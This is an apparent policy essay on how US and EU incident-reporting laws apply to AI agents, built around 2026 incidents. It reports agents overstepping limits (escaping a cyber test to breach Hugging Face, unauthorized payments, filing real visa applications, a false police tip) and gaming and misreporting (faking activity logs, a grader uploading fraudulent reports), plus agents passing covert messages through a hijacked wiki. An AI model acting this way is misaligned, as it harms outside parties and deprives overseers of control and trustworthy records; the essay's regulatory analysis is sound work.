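- On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a cyber evaluation and advised that the run did not have to stop.
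- On July 5, after the shared service had failed, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, tightened the controls and told the vendor about the flaw the next day. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

Agents reached the internet again on July 8, and between July 11 and July 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the incident response leaders did not understand at the time what the messages between agents meant. Nobody had been hurt at any of these points, so no law clearly required a report.

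In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders would need to know to judge the incident: how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the breach went undetected, whether anything similar had happened before and whether any of the harm was continuing. The technical report answers several of these questions but is much less useful for judging whether OpenAI acted properly on what it knew. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR and Redwood agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective the safeguards were or how well the company investigated and fixed the problem. Their review covered June 26 to July 13, which leaves out the warnings in May.

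### Was it a critical safety incident?

Arnold and Llerena also tested the breach against the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. The breach doesn't meet any of the three categories that require actual harm, because nobody died or was injured and the losses were far below a billion dollars. Loss of control counts only if it causes an injury, so the breach doesn't qualify in that category, even though most people would probably say that OpenAI had lost control of agents that escaped a test and attacked an unrelated party.

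That leaves the fourth category, deception of the developer, which has three elements.

The statute requires that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they might have just been using every means available, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Later evidence points toward deception. According to Mission Local's account of the findings METR and Redwood published in late August, some agents faked parts of their own activity logs. If a developer relies on those logs to monitor its agents, falsifying them fits the statute's wording well.

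The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The breach took place during an evaluation that measured skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI had not designed the evaluation to elicit deception or an attack on a real company, so Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met. A developer's lawyer could reply that prompting models to attack with the safeguards off comes close to inviting what happened.

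Finally, the event must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which is the hardest element to satisfy. Better cyber skills make an agent's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI models. Arnold and Llerena considered this breach, which had limited cost and caused no injuries, far short of the mass casualties or enormous damage that the statute covers. OpenAI's own technical report offers some support for the opposite view. It describes the first known case of a collective of agents attacking without authorization, and calls their abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape." A regulator could reasonably question whether such an event left catastrophic risk roughly unchanged.

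The case for a mandatory report is therefore stronger than it looked in July, though still not clear. OpenAI could have read the definition in good faith that month and concluded that it did not have to report to California. Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that the duty to report depends on the developer already knowing whether an event involved deception or showed greater risk, which is what reporting is meant to find out.

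A mandatory report might not have added much, because OpenAI's public post came out before California's deadline would have passed and contained more information than the state's short form requires.

### How California and the EU responded

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

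According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI has asked the state to extend the law to conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That wording would cover the Hugging Face breach.

More general US laws do little to fill the gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. State breach laws apply when personal information is exposed, but in a case like this one they could burden Hugging Face more than the company whose agents reached its data.

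OpenAI notified European authorities about the breach. Fischer and Presta doubt that it had to, since the breach arguably caused none of the harms the AI Act lists. European Commission guidance does count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

Anthropic had also told EU officials that its models gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed on October 14 that such requests had gone out but did not name the recipients. The requests cover security, external evaluation and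 how companies monitor the use of their models.

Lawyers object that the AI Act's research exemption could cover internal testing. The objection is plausible here because the model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. But the EU has been able to ask follow-up questions without first deciding whether the original report was compulsory.

### Twenty visa applications

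In Anthropic's best-known case, a model it was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The company had asked the model to fill out a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead, as Hoefer recounts from Anthropic's disclosure. The department processed none of the applications, and one of its officials told Curi and colleagues that nobody had compromised or hacked its systems.

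The State Department learned of the applications from Anthropic, the company responsible. Anthropic discovered them in late September and told the department on October 8, more than four months after the first application and more than a month after the last. It briefed the White House's Super Intelligence Force the next day and published a report that evening. In the report, Anthropic confirmed several incidents, including a false tip that a model had sent to the Philadelphia police, but did not go into detail about the other government agencies.

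No reporting law clearly required Anthropic to tell anyone. Nobody was hurt, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model deceived Anthropic. Cyber incident rules do not fit either, because the form was open to the public and the model did not need to break in. Even OpenAI's proposed amendment in California would not cover the case, since the model bypassed no security control. Yet this disclosure led the White House to demand immediate reporting from every developer.

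### When an outsider runs the test

In July 2026, a model acted against a real software project during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. GovAI's summary of recent incidents includes an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project and lists government evaluators among the few sources from which the public has learned about such incidents.

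The American state laws and the EU's AI Act require the developer to report. Here the evaluator ran the test and was better placed to know what had happened, but it owed no report under any of those laws because it is not a developer. The developer could report only what it learned from the evaluator or from its own records.

The deception category covers only deception of the developer, so a model that tricks the maintainer of a software project falls outside it.

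In a comparable case, Google said on September 18 that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed credentials it believed were within the scope of the exercise. An outside lab ran the test. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A private lab that depends on developers for work may find it harder than a public institute to publish its own mistakes, which is a reason to decide in advance who has to report when a test goes wrong.

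### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI has published more incidents than the law clearly requires. It began listing them on a public page after the Hugging Face breach, and outside pressure helped the list grow.

Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring, writing about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI confirmed this on September 5 and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. Reuters had established that the company's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before they said anything. According to PYMNTS, citing Reuters, OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behavior. There was no such standard, but its absence does not explain a delay of several weeks very well.

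*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on September 16 OpenAI disclosed six incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally. By October 16, its disclosure page listed 19 incidents, which dated from January to October 6, with most in May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose most of them until months afterward. The four cases it added that week had all happened in June, and it had learned of three of them only in August or September.

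In one case, which OpenAI rated "critical," a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site had blocked its first request. In another, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found and had no permission to use. On October 6, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

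The grader case may come closer to California's deception category than the more dramatic ones. Developers monitor their models partly through graders, so a grader that falsifies its findings is arguably deceiving the developer to subvert that monitoring. But it is doubtful, as it was for Hugging Face, that the event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. No law clearly required OpenAI to publish this case or any of the other 18.

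Because the series is voluntary, OpenAI decides which cases to publish, how to rate them and how much to say. It did not name the government website in the hospital data case, and did not immediately answer when *Fortune* asked which one it was, so readers cannot check whether the site's owner knows what happened.

OpenAI's formal filings in Europe are hard to interpret too. The Commission says the company has filed an incident report on the German wiki but would not say when, although the law requires reports "without undue delay." In a separate incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office was aware of the incident and in touch with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to make a required report, but concedes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious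 an incident must be to require one. OpenAI may have had a good reason for treating the two cases differently, but there is no public threshold it can cite.

### What the published cases can show

The public knows about an incident only if somebody detected it and somebody then disclosed it. Such a sample is good evidence that certain things happen, because one solid case is enough to establish each of them. Agents under test do reach real organizations, developers can take months to notice, and a reporting law can be in force without clearly covering any of it.

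The sample can't show how common such incidents are or which developer has the most. OpenAI's list is long partly because, after the Hugging Face breach, the company reviewed millions of past model runs and extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. A competitor that had never searched its records would have a shorter list and might look safer.

Trends are just as hard to read. Most of OpenAI's cases date from May or June, but that may reflect delays in finding cases rather than an improvement over the summer. If cases typically take two or three months to surface, a list compiled in mid-October will contain few from August and September, regardless of how the agents behaved. The typical delay is probably longer than in the known cases, because the incidents that take longest to find are not on the list yet.

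Publicity also affects when companies disclose incidents. On July 31, days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked three organizations (Fortune, 2026). Meta disclosed a similar breach around the same time. One company's disclosure probably prompted the others to check their records, or made it easier for them to come forward, since the incidents themselves are unlikely to have happened so close together.

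Some developers have known about incidents that the public did not. OpenAI knew about the German wiki for weeks before it confirmed the story, and Google said nothing publicly about its Gemini test until a newspaper contacted it. It seems very likely that developers now know about other incidents that the public does not.

Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws, but they can judge only public ones. California keeps developers' reports confidential and doesn't have to issue an annual summary until 2027, so a developer could have reported something worse than the Hugging Face breach without the public knowing.

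## Does a definition written for intrusions fit an AI model's own behavior?

Whether a developer had to report the incidents of 2026 depended mostly on definitions, and the AI laws define only the worst events. California and New York define a "critical safety incident" and the EU defines a "serious incident", but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that none of them defines "incident" itself. US cybersecurity law does, and a legislator who wanted a broader AI rule could borrow that definition. It would work well for some AI events but give odd results for others, because the statute protects information, and an AI agent can do harm without compromising any.

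### The cyber definition

The definition is in the U.S. Code's *Title 44*, among provisions on how federal agencies secure their information. An incident is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," any of three properties of information or an information system:

- Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see or disclose the information. A thief who copies patient records violates it.
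- Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed the information, and that people can verify where it came from.
- Availability means that people who need the information can get it promptly and reliably. Ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays, attacks availability.

Because the statute uses the word "jeopardizes", an intruder who has obtained an administrator's password has arguably caused an incident before opening any files. The phrase "without lawful authority" excludes, for example, a security tester whom the organization has hired to break in.

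The definition also has a policy clause. An occurrence counts if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, a law, a security policy or procedure, or an acceptable use policy (an organization's rules on what people may do with its computers), even if no data is affected. Read literally, the clause covers an employee who lends a colleague a password. That breadth does little harm in a statute about how agencies manage their own security, but a law that required a report of every such event would overwhelm the authority receiving the reports. CIRCIA requires reports only of substantial incidents.

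### An incident that starts with the model

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, defined a different kind of incident, in which the AI system itself oversteps its limits. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI. According to gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), the guidance focuses particularly on models that are not yet deployed or that run with reduced safeguards.

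A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only limits that the operator imposed to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside the developer.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. This rules out prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material the agent reads, such as a web page. It also rules out backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone deliberately planted in the model. Hoefer observes that a jailbreak and an agent's own breach of its limits can produce similar headlines, although only the jailbreak involves a person trying to make the system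 misbehave.

The agencies do not define "operator". During training or testing, the operator is normally whoever runs the exercise. After release, one company may run an agent while its customers give it tasks. Suppose a well-meaning customer asks a purchasing agent to exceed the company's spending limit, and it does. The customer is neither the operator nor an adversary, so on a literal reading the agent acted without instruction, even though it did what the customer asked. The agencies probably did not intend that result.

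The guidance also does not define "significant." It says severity can depend on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, and it lists severity scores as future work. But "significant" describes the action rather than the harm, so an agent that interferes with its own monitoring could cause a control incident even if nothing else goes wrong.

The definition has to count implicit limits because no operator can list everything an agent must not do. For example, Anthropic gave its model a practice copy of the visa form, which made it clear enough that the model should not file real applications. If only written limits counted, the operator with the fewest rules would have the fewest incidents. But people often notice an implicit limit only after an agent has crossed it, and by then the operator may prefer to deny that it existed.

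### Source and target

The agencies compare their definition with the one in Title 44. They explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas information or an information system is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

One event can meet both the cyber definition and the control definition. The cyber definition depends on what was put at risk, regardless of who or what was responsible. The control definition depends on what acted and does not require any damage to information.

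For example, Fischer and Presta recount that an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. This was a cybersecurity incident for the government, because an outsider had entered its system without authority, and a control incident for OpenAI if nobody had directed the agent to do it.

The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police appears to be only a control incident. The model contacted an outside organization when it should not have, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it broke into anything. The guidance lists unauthorized communications, payments, and movement of physical machinery among the control incidents that need not involve cybersecurity. The policy clause in Title 44 might technically cover the tip, since false reports to the police can be illegal, but that reading would also make every hoax call a cybersecurity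 incident.

NSA's (2026) press release announcing the guidance described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent." This wording adds a requirement of real-world impact to the guidance's formal definition and replaces the operator's limits with the user's intentions. An agent that falsified its logs inside a developer's laboratory would meet the formal definition but might not meet the press release's version. The three examples in the press release are unsanctioned network activity, moving sensitive data and breaking into systems, all of which a cybersecurity team would already recognize.

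### Four kinds of AI event

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of workshop slides by NIST staff, had drawn a similar line in May. It separates incidents in which AI is the object of an attack from those in which AI is the subject, meaning that its use or malfunction causes harm. This is a good start, but it groups a criminal who misuses a model with a model that misbehaves unprompted. It also leaves out dangers that a developer discovers before any harm occurs. Dividing AI events into four kinds makes it easier to see where the cyber definition works.

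Theft of a model's weights fits the cyber definition almost perfectly. The weights are confidential information, the thief has no authority to copy them, and the developer is the victim. For this case, the cyber definition is better than California's, which also requires a death or injury. The cyber definition still fits if an agent copies out its own weights without permission, which would also be a control incident.

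Distillation is harder to classify. Someone who distills a model trains another model on its answers and may never access the original's weights. Raunak and Cihon list distilling a model to produce an uncensored version under misuse, separately from model theft, although the developer may lose much the same thing in both cases.

Misuse by a user fits the definition less well. If a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, the bank has a cybersecurity incident, but the developer does not have one in the usual sense, because nobody has compromised its systems and the model did what the user asked. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, describes AI as a possible target of a cyber incident, a "force-multiplier" that runs an attack campaign for someone, or a deceiver that writes more convincing phishing messages. Nelson places the deceiver role outside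 the working definition shared by NIST and CISA.

Misuse that threatens no computer system, such as a request for help with a biological weapon, is an even worse fit. Only the policy clause could cover it, and that clause would also cover any other request the developer's terms forbid. The control definition excludes misuse by design, because an adversary gave the instruction.

When an AI agent does something it wasn't instructed to do, whether the cyber definition fits depends on whose systems the agent enters. If it breaks into another organization's network, that organization has had an incident under the definition. But the organization may not know that an AI agent was responsible. The most useful things the developer knows are what the agent was supposed to be doing and which limit failed, and a definition based on endangered data gives the developer no reason to report either.

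"Without lawful authority" is awkward to apply if the agent never leaves the developer's own network, because the developer owns both the agent and the network and may have given the agent valid credentials. An agent that makes an unapproved payment from an account it can legitimately use does not compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the payment system. Raunak and Cihon's working definition would not necessarily help, since it covers a malfunction only if harm results. The main advantage of the control definition is that it does not require harm.

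That leaves dangerous capabilities and flaws that a developer finds in testing. A test may show that a model can help design a pathogen, or that one of its safeguards fails in a predictable way. Nothing has occurred apart from the test, which the developer authorized. Cybersecurity classes weaknesses that somebody could exploit as vulnerabilities rather than incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that vulnerabilities often receive a number in a formal catalogue, CVE, so that people can track and fix them. A faulty safeguard could go into a similar catalogue. A dangerous capability fits less well, because it may come from the same general skill that makes the model useful, and there may be nothing to patch.

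Neither definition of an incident covers these discoveries. Legislators who want to hear about them need to impose a separate duty, such as California's requirement for regular summaries of risk from internal use.

| Kind of event | Does the cyber definition fit? | Does the control definition fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Yes | Only if an agent takes them without instruction |
| Misuse by a user | Yes for an organization whose systems the user attacks; poorly for the developer | No, because an adversary instructed the model |
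| Uninstructed action by an agent | Yes if it puts data or systems at risk without authority; otherwise doubtful | Yes, if the action is significant and breaches the operator's limits |
| Dangerous capability or flaw found in testing | No; a flaw is closer to a vulnerability | No |

### What counted as an instruction?

Applying the control definition to a real case requires reconstructing what the agent was told, which is difficult. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish agents from simpler AI systems by the kind of request they handle. A simpler system performs a task, often in a single exchange, while an agent pursues a goal and works out the steps itself. Nearly every step an agent takes is therefore uninstructed in the narrow sense that no one specified it, even though nearly every step serves the instruction in a broad sense.

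In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had told its agents to carry out cyberattacks, though not against a real company, so the breach was instructed in one sense but not in another. Google's Gemini model guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of its exercise. Deciding whether someone "instructed" those steps requires knowing what limits the operator had set.

An investigator must also rule out an adversary, which is hard because commands can reach an agent through a document, its stored memory or a message from another agent. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on the views of 23 experts, warn that harmless-looking prompts and data can develop into an attack as an agent reasons about them. They recommend recording what agents read from and write to memory, and how they delegate work to one another, so that investigators can trace where a breach began.

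Establishing the cause of an incident takes time and depends on the developer having kept the logs. Investigators might find a planted command a month later, showing that an apparent control incident was an attack on the agent. The developer cannot be expected to know this on the first day, so a good rule would require the initial report either way.

### Deception or a crossed boundary

Deception is harder still to establish. An investigator can show that an entry in an activity log is false, but to show that the model meant to mislead its developer, the investigator must also explain why the model wrote it. The model may have been hiding something, it may have learned in training that complete-looking records earn higher scores, or it may have made a mistake. Pustozerova and colleagues caution that when people and agents interact, there may be no single true account of an incident.

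US computer crime law has a similar problem with intent. Fischer and Presta note that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must show that whoever got into a computer without permission meant to do so. When an AI agent acts by itself, it is unclear whose intention a prosecutor would have to prove.

Deception still matters because a model that conceals its actions undermines every safeguard that depends on seeing them, whereas an agent that strayed from a badly labeled test may need only a better label. A deception requirement also keeps the number of reports down, which matters to a small office.

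The developer then has to decide whether there was deception before it knows whether a report is due, as Arnold and Llerena found with the Hugging Face breach. "Loss of control", the other phrase in the state laws that might cover an agent's own behavior, is no easier to apply. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions for one that policymakers could use, but they varied too much, and borrowing from defense, aviation and nuclear power did not solve the problem.

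A rule based on a crossed boundary relies mainly on observable facts, such as what the operator allowed and what the agent did. But agents may cross minor limits all the time, so which crossings must be reported depends on how the authority interprets "significant". Because the operator sets the limits, a developer could also reduce its incident count by allowing its agents to do more. Counting implicit limits makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

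A crossed boundary is a better trigger for a report than deception, which can be a question on the form instead. NIS2's early warning treats malice this way, and reporters need only say whether they suspect it. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification system for AI failures that marks each label as "known" or "potential". A report could mark deception the same way, so a developer could raise the possibility without having to prove it.

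### One incident or thousands?

Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents among the field's unsolved problems. A recurring failure may be one incident or many. Anthropic's model submitted 20 visa applications on two occasions three months apart, which could reasonably count as one incident, two or 20. But people treat the Hugging Face breach as a single incident, though the agents took many thousands of actions.

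The problem grows when many customers use the same model. A faulty coding agent might delete a few files at each of ten thousand companies. In a typical cyber incident, each victim reports its own loss and the authority adds up the reports. Here, the developer may be the only organization that can see that the losses have a common cause.

How incidents are counted can determine whether a law applies. The state laws' $1 billion threshold for property damage applies to "a single incident". If an AI system destroyed $1,000 worth of property for each of two million people, the $2 billion total would exceed the threshold if it counted as one incident, but not if each person's loss counted separately. The count could also affect penalties, since California sets its maximum fine per violation, and a company that failed to report 20 linked events might have committed one violation or 20.

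The start of an incident can also be unclear. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend describing an agent incident as a trajectory, meaning the series of steps that led to the harmful result, including the agent's reasoning and use of tools and memory. Under that approach, the messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May could be part of the July breach.

For most purposes, it would make sense to group events by cause. A developer would file one report for each recurring behavior in a given model, stating how often it happened, when, and whom it affected. Any damage threshold would apply to the total damage. The cause may be uncertain at first, so the authority should be able to split or merge reports later. But grouping should not delay or replace notice to the people affected. For example, a police department investigating a false tip needs notice about that tip, and knowing that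 the State Department has a related problem would not help it.

### One report or two?

If some events are both cyber and control incidents, legislators have to choose between a combined report and separate ones.

The argument for separate reports is that security and safety incidents require different facts. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that security protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, while safety protects outsiders from the AI system, so a security report needs more information about the attacker. CISA's new form, with its questions about malware and hacking techniques, would give an official little information about an agent's false police tip. The official would need to know the agent's task, its permissions and the limit it crossed. Healey's argument that governments should design each report around a purpose also supports separate reports. In NIST's plans in May,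 Raunak and Cihon proposed separate projects, one to update cyber response practices for attacks on AI and another to deal with misuse and malfunction.

However, a developer may not know at first which kind of incident it has. In July, OpenAI's staff did not immediately connect the unusual activity in their own systems with the Hugging Face break-in. If cyber and control incidents went to different offices on different deadlines, a developer would have to classify an event before understanding it. Separate reports would also add to the duplication that already burdens cyber reporting.

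Federal bodies have not settled on either approach. The October guidance covers only control incidents and near misses, and recommends notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly. Hoefer notes that the White House task force is looking at a wider range of incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report in November that covers attacks on AI systems as well as misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. However, its list of future work still has separate items for updating NIST's cyber guide and for creating new resources for model developers.

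According to Sidhu and colleagues, conflicting legal definitions cause much more friction than conflicting classification schemes, because companies' obligations depend on the definitions, while a database can use several schemes at once. So a law could impose a single duty to notify, triggered by the definition of either a cyber incident or a control incident, and let the authority label the event as one or both.

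In practice, the developer would send one short first notice, and the authority would follow up with questions suited to the event. After a theft of weights, it would ask about the intruder and what was taken. After an uninstructed action, it would ask about the task, the limits and the agent's permissions. An organization whose systems an agent had entered would still make its own cyber report where the law required one, because it holds different evidence from the developer. In the Medicare case, Australian officials were best placed to describe what the agent reached, and OpenAI was best placed to explain what the agent had been doing there. If both reports carried the same reference number, the authority would know that they described one event.

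## How serious must an event be before a report is due?

Any definition broad enough to cover both cyber incidents and control incidents will also cover many trivial ones. An agent that opens a file it shouldn't have has crossed a limit, but the event is too minor to report to a government. Reporting laws therefore set a severity threshold, and the thresholds in cyber and AI laws differ widely. CISA's proposed rule would require a company to report a ransomware attack that locked one of its core business systems, while California does not require a developer to report the theft of its best model unless someone dies or is injured.

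### CIRCIA's "substantial" test

CIRCIA requires reports only of "substantial" cyber incidents. Congress set a minimum for what that word covers and left the rest to the agency. In its April 2024 proposal, CISA treated an incident as substantial if it leads to any one of four results for the organization:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in its information systems or network
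- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operational systems and processes
- a disruption of its ability to do business, run industrial operations, or deliver goods or services
- unauthorized access to its systems or nonpublic information through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider, or a compromised supply chain.

Whether a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability is substantial depends on factors such as the volume of data and how long the loss lasts. A large data breach would normally count. Even an intruder's brief access to a high-value target, such as administrators' credentials, could count. An outage of a few minutes on a public website normally would not, although it might for a webmail provider, whose website is its service.

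An incident can meet the safety test without causing an accident. For example, an attack on a water plant would probably qualify if it noticeably raised the chance of a hazardous chemical release, even if nothing leaked. This is the closest the proposal comes to covering near misses.

The statute doesn't specify how serious a disruption to business must be, but CISA interprets it as requiring some degree of seriousness. A hospital that can't operate because ransomware has hit its records supplier would have to report, but a company that briefly reroutes its network traffic typically would not.

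A company would have to report unauthorized access gained through a supplier, however little damage it does. For example, if a tampered software update let an intruder into its business systems, the company would have to report it even without evidence that anyone took data. CISA cites the SolarWinds attack to explain that each victim's loss may look small, and that the government can see the scale of such an attack only if many victims report.

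In every case, the impact must actually have occurred. CIRCIA drops "imminently" from the general federal definition of an incident, so blocked phishing attempts and malware quarantined by antivirus software typically fall outside the rule. CISA acknowledged good policy reasons for also covering potential harm, but concluded that the statute didn't allow it. A model definition that the Department of Homeland Security recommended to federal agencies also includes incidents still under investigation that "could reasonably lead to" one of the listed impacts.

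One detail that would cause trouble in an AI law is that all four results concern the reporting organization. CISA explains that a service provider whose failure harms its customers must report only if the rule also covers the provider and the provider itself suffers substantial effects. If an AI law copied this, a hospital would have to report that an agent had broken into its network, but the agent's developer would not.

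Congress told CISA to exclude any incident that someone causes in good faith at the request of the system's owner, such as a security test that accidentally takes down a service. CISA interprets this exclusion to cover a provider's test of its own systems that accidentally affects its customers. Several of the AI incidents of 2026 began in tests that the developer had authorized, so a developer could try to use similar wording to exempt such incidents. An AI law would need to limit the exclusion to systems whose owners had agreed to the test.

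### Would the test flood CISA with minor reports?

Speakers at the June town halls warned that the definition would bring in too many minor reports. Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) records that written comments had already raised this concern. The objection has some force, because "substantial" and "serious" call for judgment, and a cautious company will often report when in doubt, which is one of the options CISA recommends. If each of the roughly 316,000 organizations the rule might cover filed one doubtful report every ten years, the agency would receive more than 30,000 a year.

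In 2024, CISA thought the statutory minimum was already high enough to exclude routine incidents. The agency may set a higher threshold but not a lower one, so it has the power to raise it, as companies are asking. In February 2026 it invited examples of incidents that should not count as substantial. From CISA's questions at the town halls, Fein and colleagues infer that it may add clarifications and perhaps ask for less detail in reports, but they expect the requirements to change little overall.

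The final rule will therefore most likely keep the same four results and give more guidance about what falls short of them. But its text is not yet public, and companies got one more chance to argue for changes when it went to the White House, as Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

### Waiting for harm

The AI laws are unlikely to produce a flood of reports, because three of the four categories in the state laws require actual harm and the EU's list consists almost entirely of harms. Arnold and Llerena object that a law limited to deaths and massive damage gives the government little information that it and the public would not get anyway. Police, hospitals and journalists would already be at the scene.

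Officials would notice an outbreak that killed 50 people, but they might not discover for months that a model had helped someone design the pathogen, because the evidence would be in the developer's logs. The government can therefore still learn something important from a report filed after a disaster, though the report would come too late to help the victims.

Arnold and Llerena object to the deception category because a report should not depend on facts that only an investigation can establish. The same objection applies to the harm categories, since a developer may not know at first whether its model contributed to a disaster or was only incidentally involved.

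CIRCIA's proposed rule handles this better by requiring an organization to report once it reasonably believes that unauthorized activity caused the damage, even if it has not confirmed the cause. CISA reasoned that waiting for confirmation would defeat the purpose of early warning. New York and Illinois also use a reasonable-belief standard, but it doesn't solve the problem with the deception category, because the developer would still need a reasonable belief about every element, including the increase in catastrophic risk.

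Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even without harm, and would make deception one of several sufficient grounds for a report. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed something similar in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in Congress on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face. According to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, three of the bill's four reporting triggers don't require harm: unauthorized access to model weights, deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it, and loss of control. The bill would also override the state reporting laws.

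### The case for a narrow duty

The Frontier Model Forum wants lawmakers to tie reportable incidents to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, and would leave near misses to voluntary channels. That would suit its members, but the proposal should still be considered on its merits.

If developers had to report every crossing of a minor limit, officials would have to find the important report among hundreds of unimportant ones. A vague duty makes this worse because each company will interpret it differently. One developer might report every odd log entry and another only actual break-ins, and nobody could sensibly compare their reports.

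A broad duty could also make developers share less with one another. If an engineer's rough observation might be reportable, a lawyer will want to review it first, so other companies will learn less about it, and later. The forum credits its first year of information sharing with specific safety and security improvements at member firms. Cyber law also offers some support for a narrower duty, since CISA's proposal excludes attacks that a company's defenses stopped in time.

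Experience in other industries supports setting precise thresholds. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical fields in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They warn that vague thresholds help companies avoid reporting. When the federal auto safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety. One manufacturer later issued a recall for the problems the regulator had identified.

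Precise rules can also fail. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies relied on the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. A 2023 study that Wei and Heim cite found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap.

The forum's case for precise triggers is stronger than its case for leaving near misses to voluntary channels. Unauthorized copying of a model's weights is as precise a trigger as a death, and a developer can often establish it sooner than it can trace a death to its model. Voluntary channels also help the government only if their reports reach it, and the forum is still exploring what to share with governments.

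### What near misses can teach

Near misses are valuable because they are far more common than disasters. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. An authority that collected only the major-harm cases would have missed more than 99% of these incidents. Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as frequent as harmful events.

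These figures come from healthcare and don't establish a rate for AI. The hospital percentages cover only reported incidents, and the 300-to-1 estimate depends on how broadly "near miss" is defined. Hospitals also see similar errors repeatedly, so counting them can reveal patterns, but a frontier model may be obsolete before anyone has collected enough cases to find any. Wei and Heim suggest only that AI near misses may be similarly valuable if AI incidents follow similar proportions.

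They also cite evidence that reducing near misses can reduce harmful events, which makes sense when both have the same causes. For example, OpenAI's agents accessed the internet without authorization in May, which in hindsight looks like an early version of the July breach.

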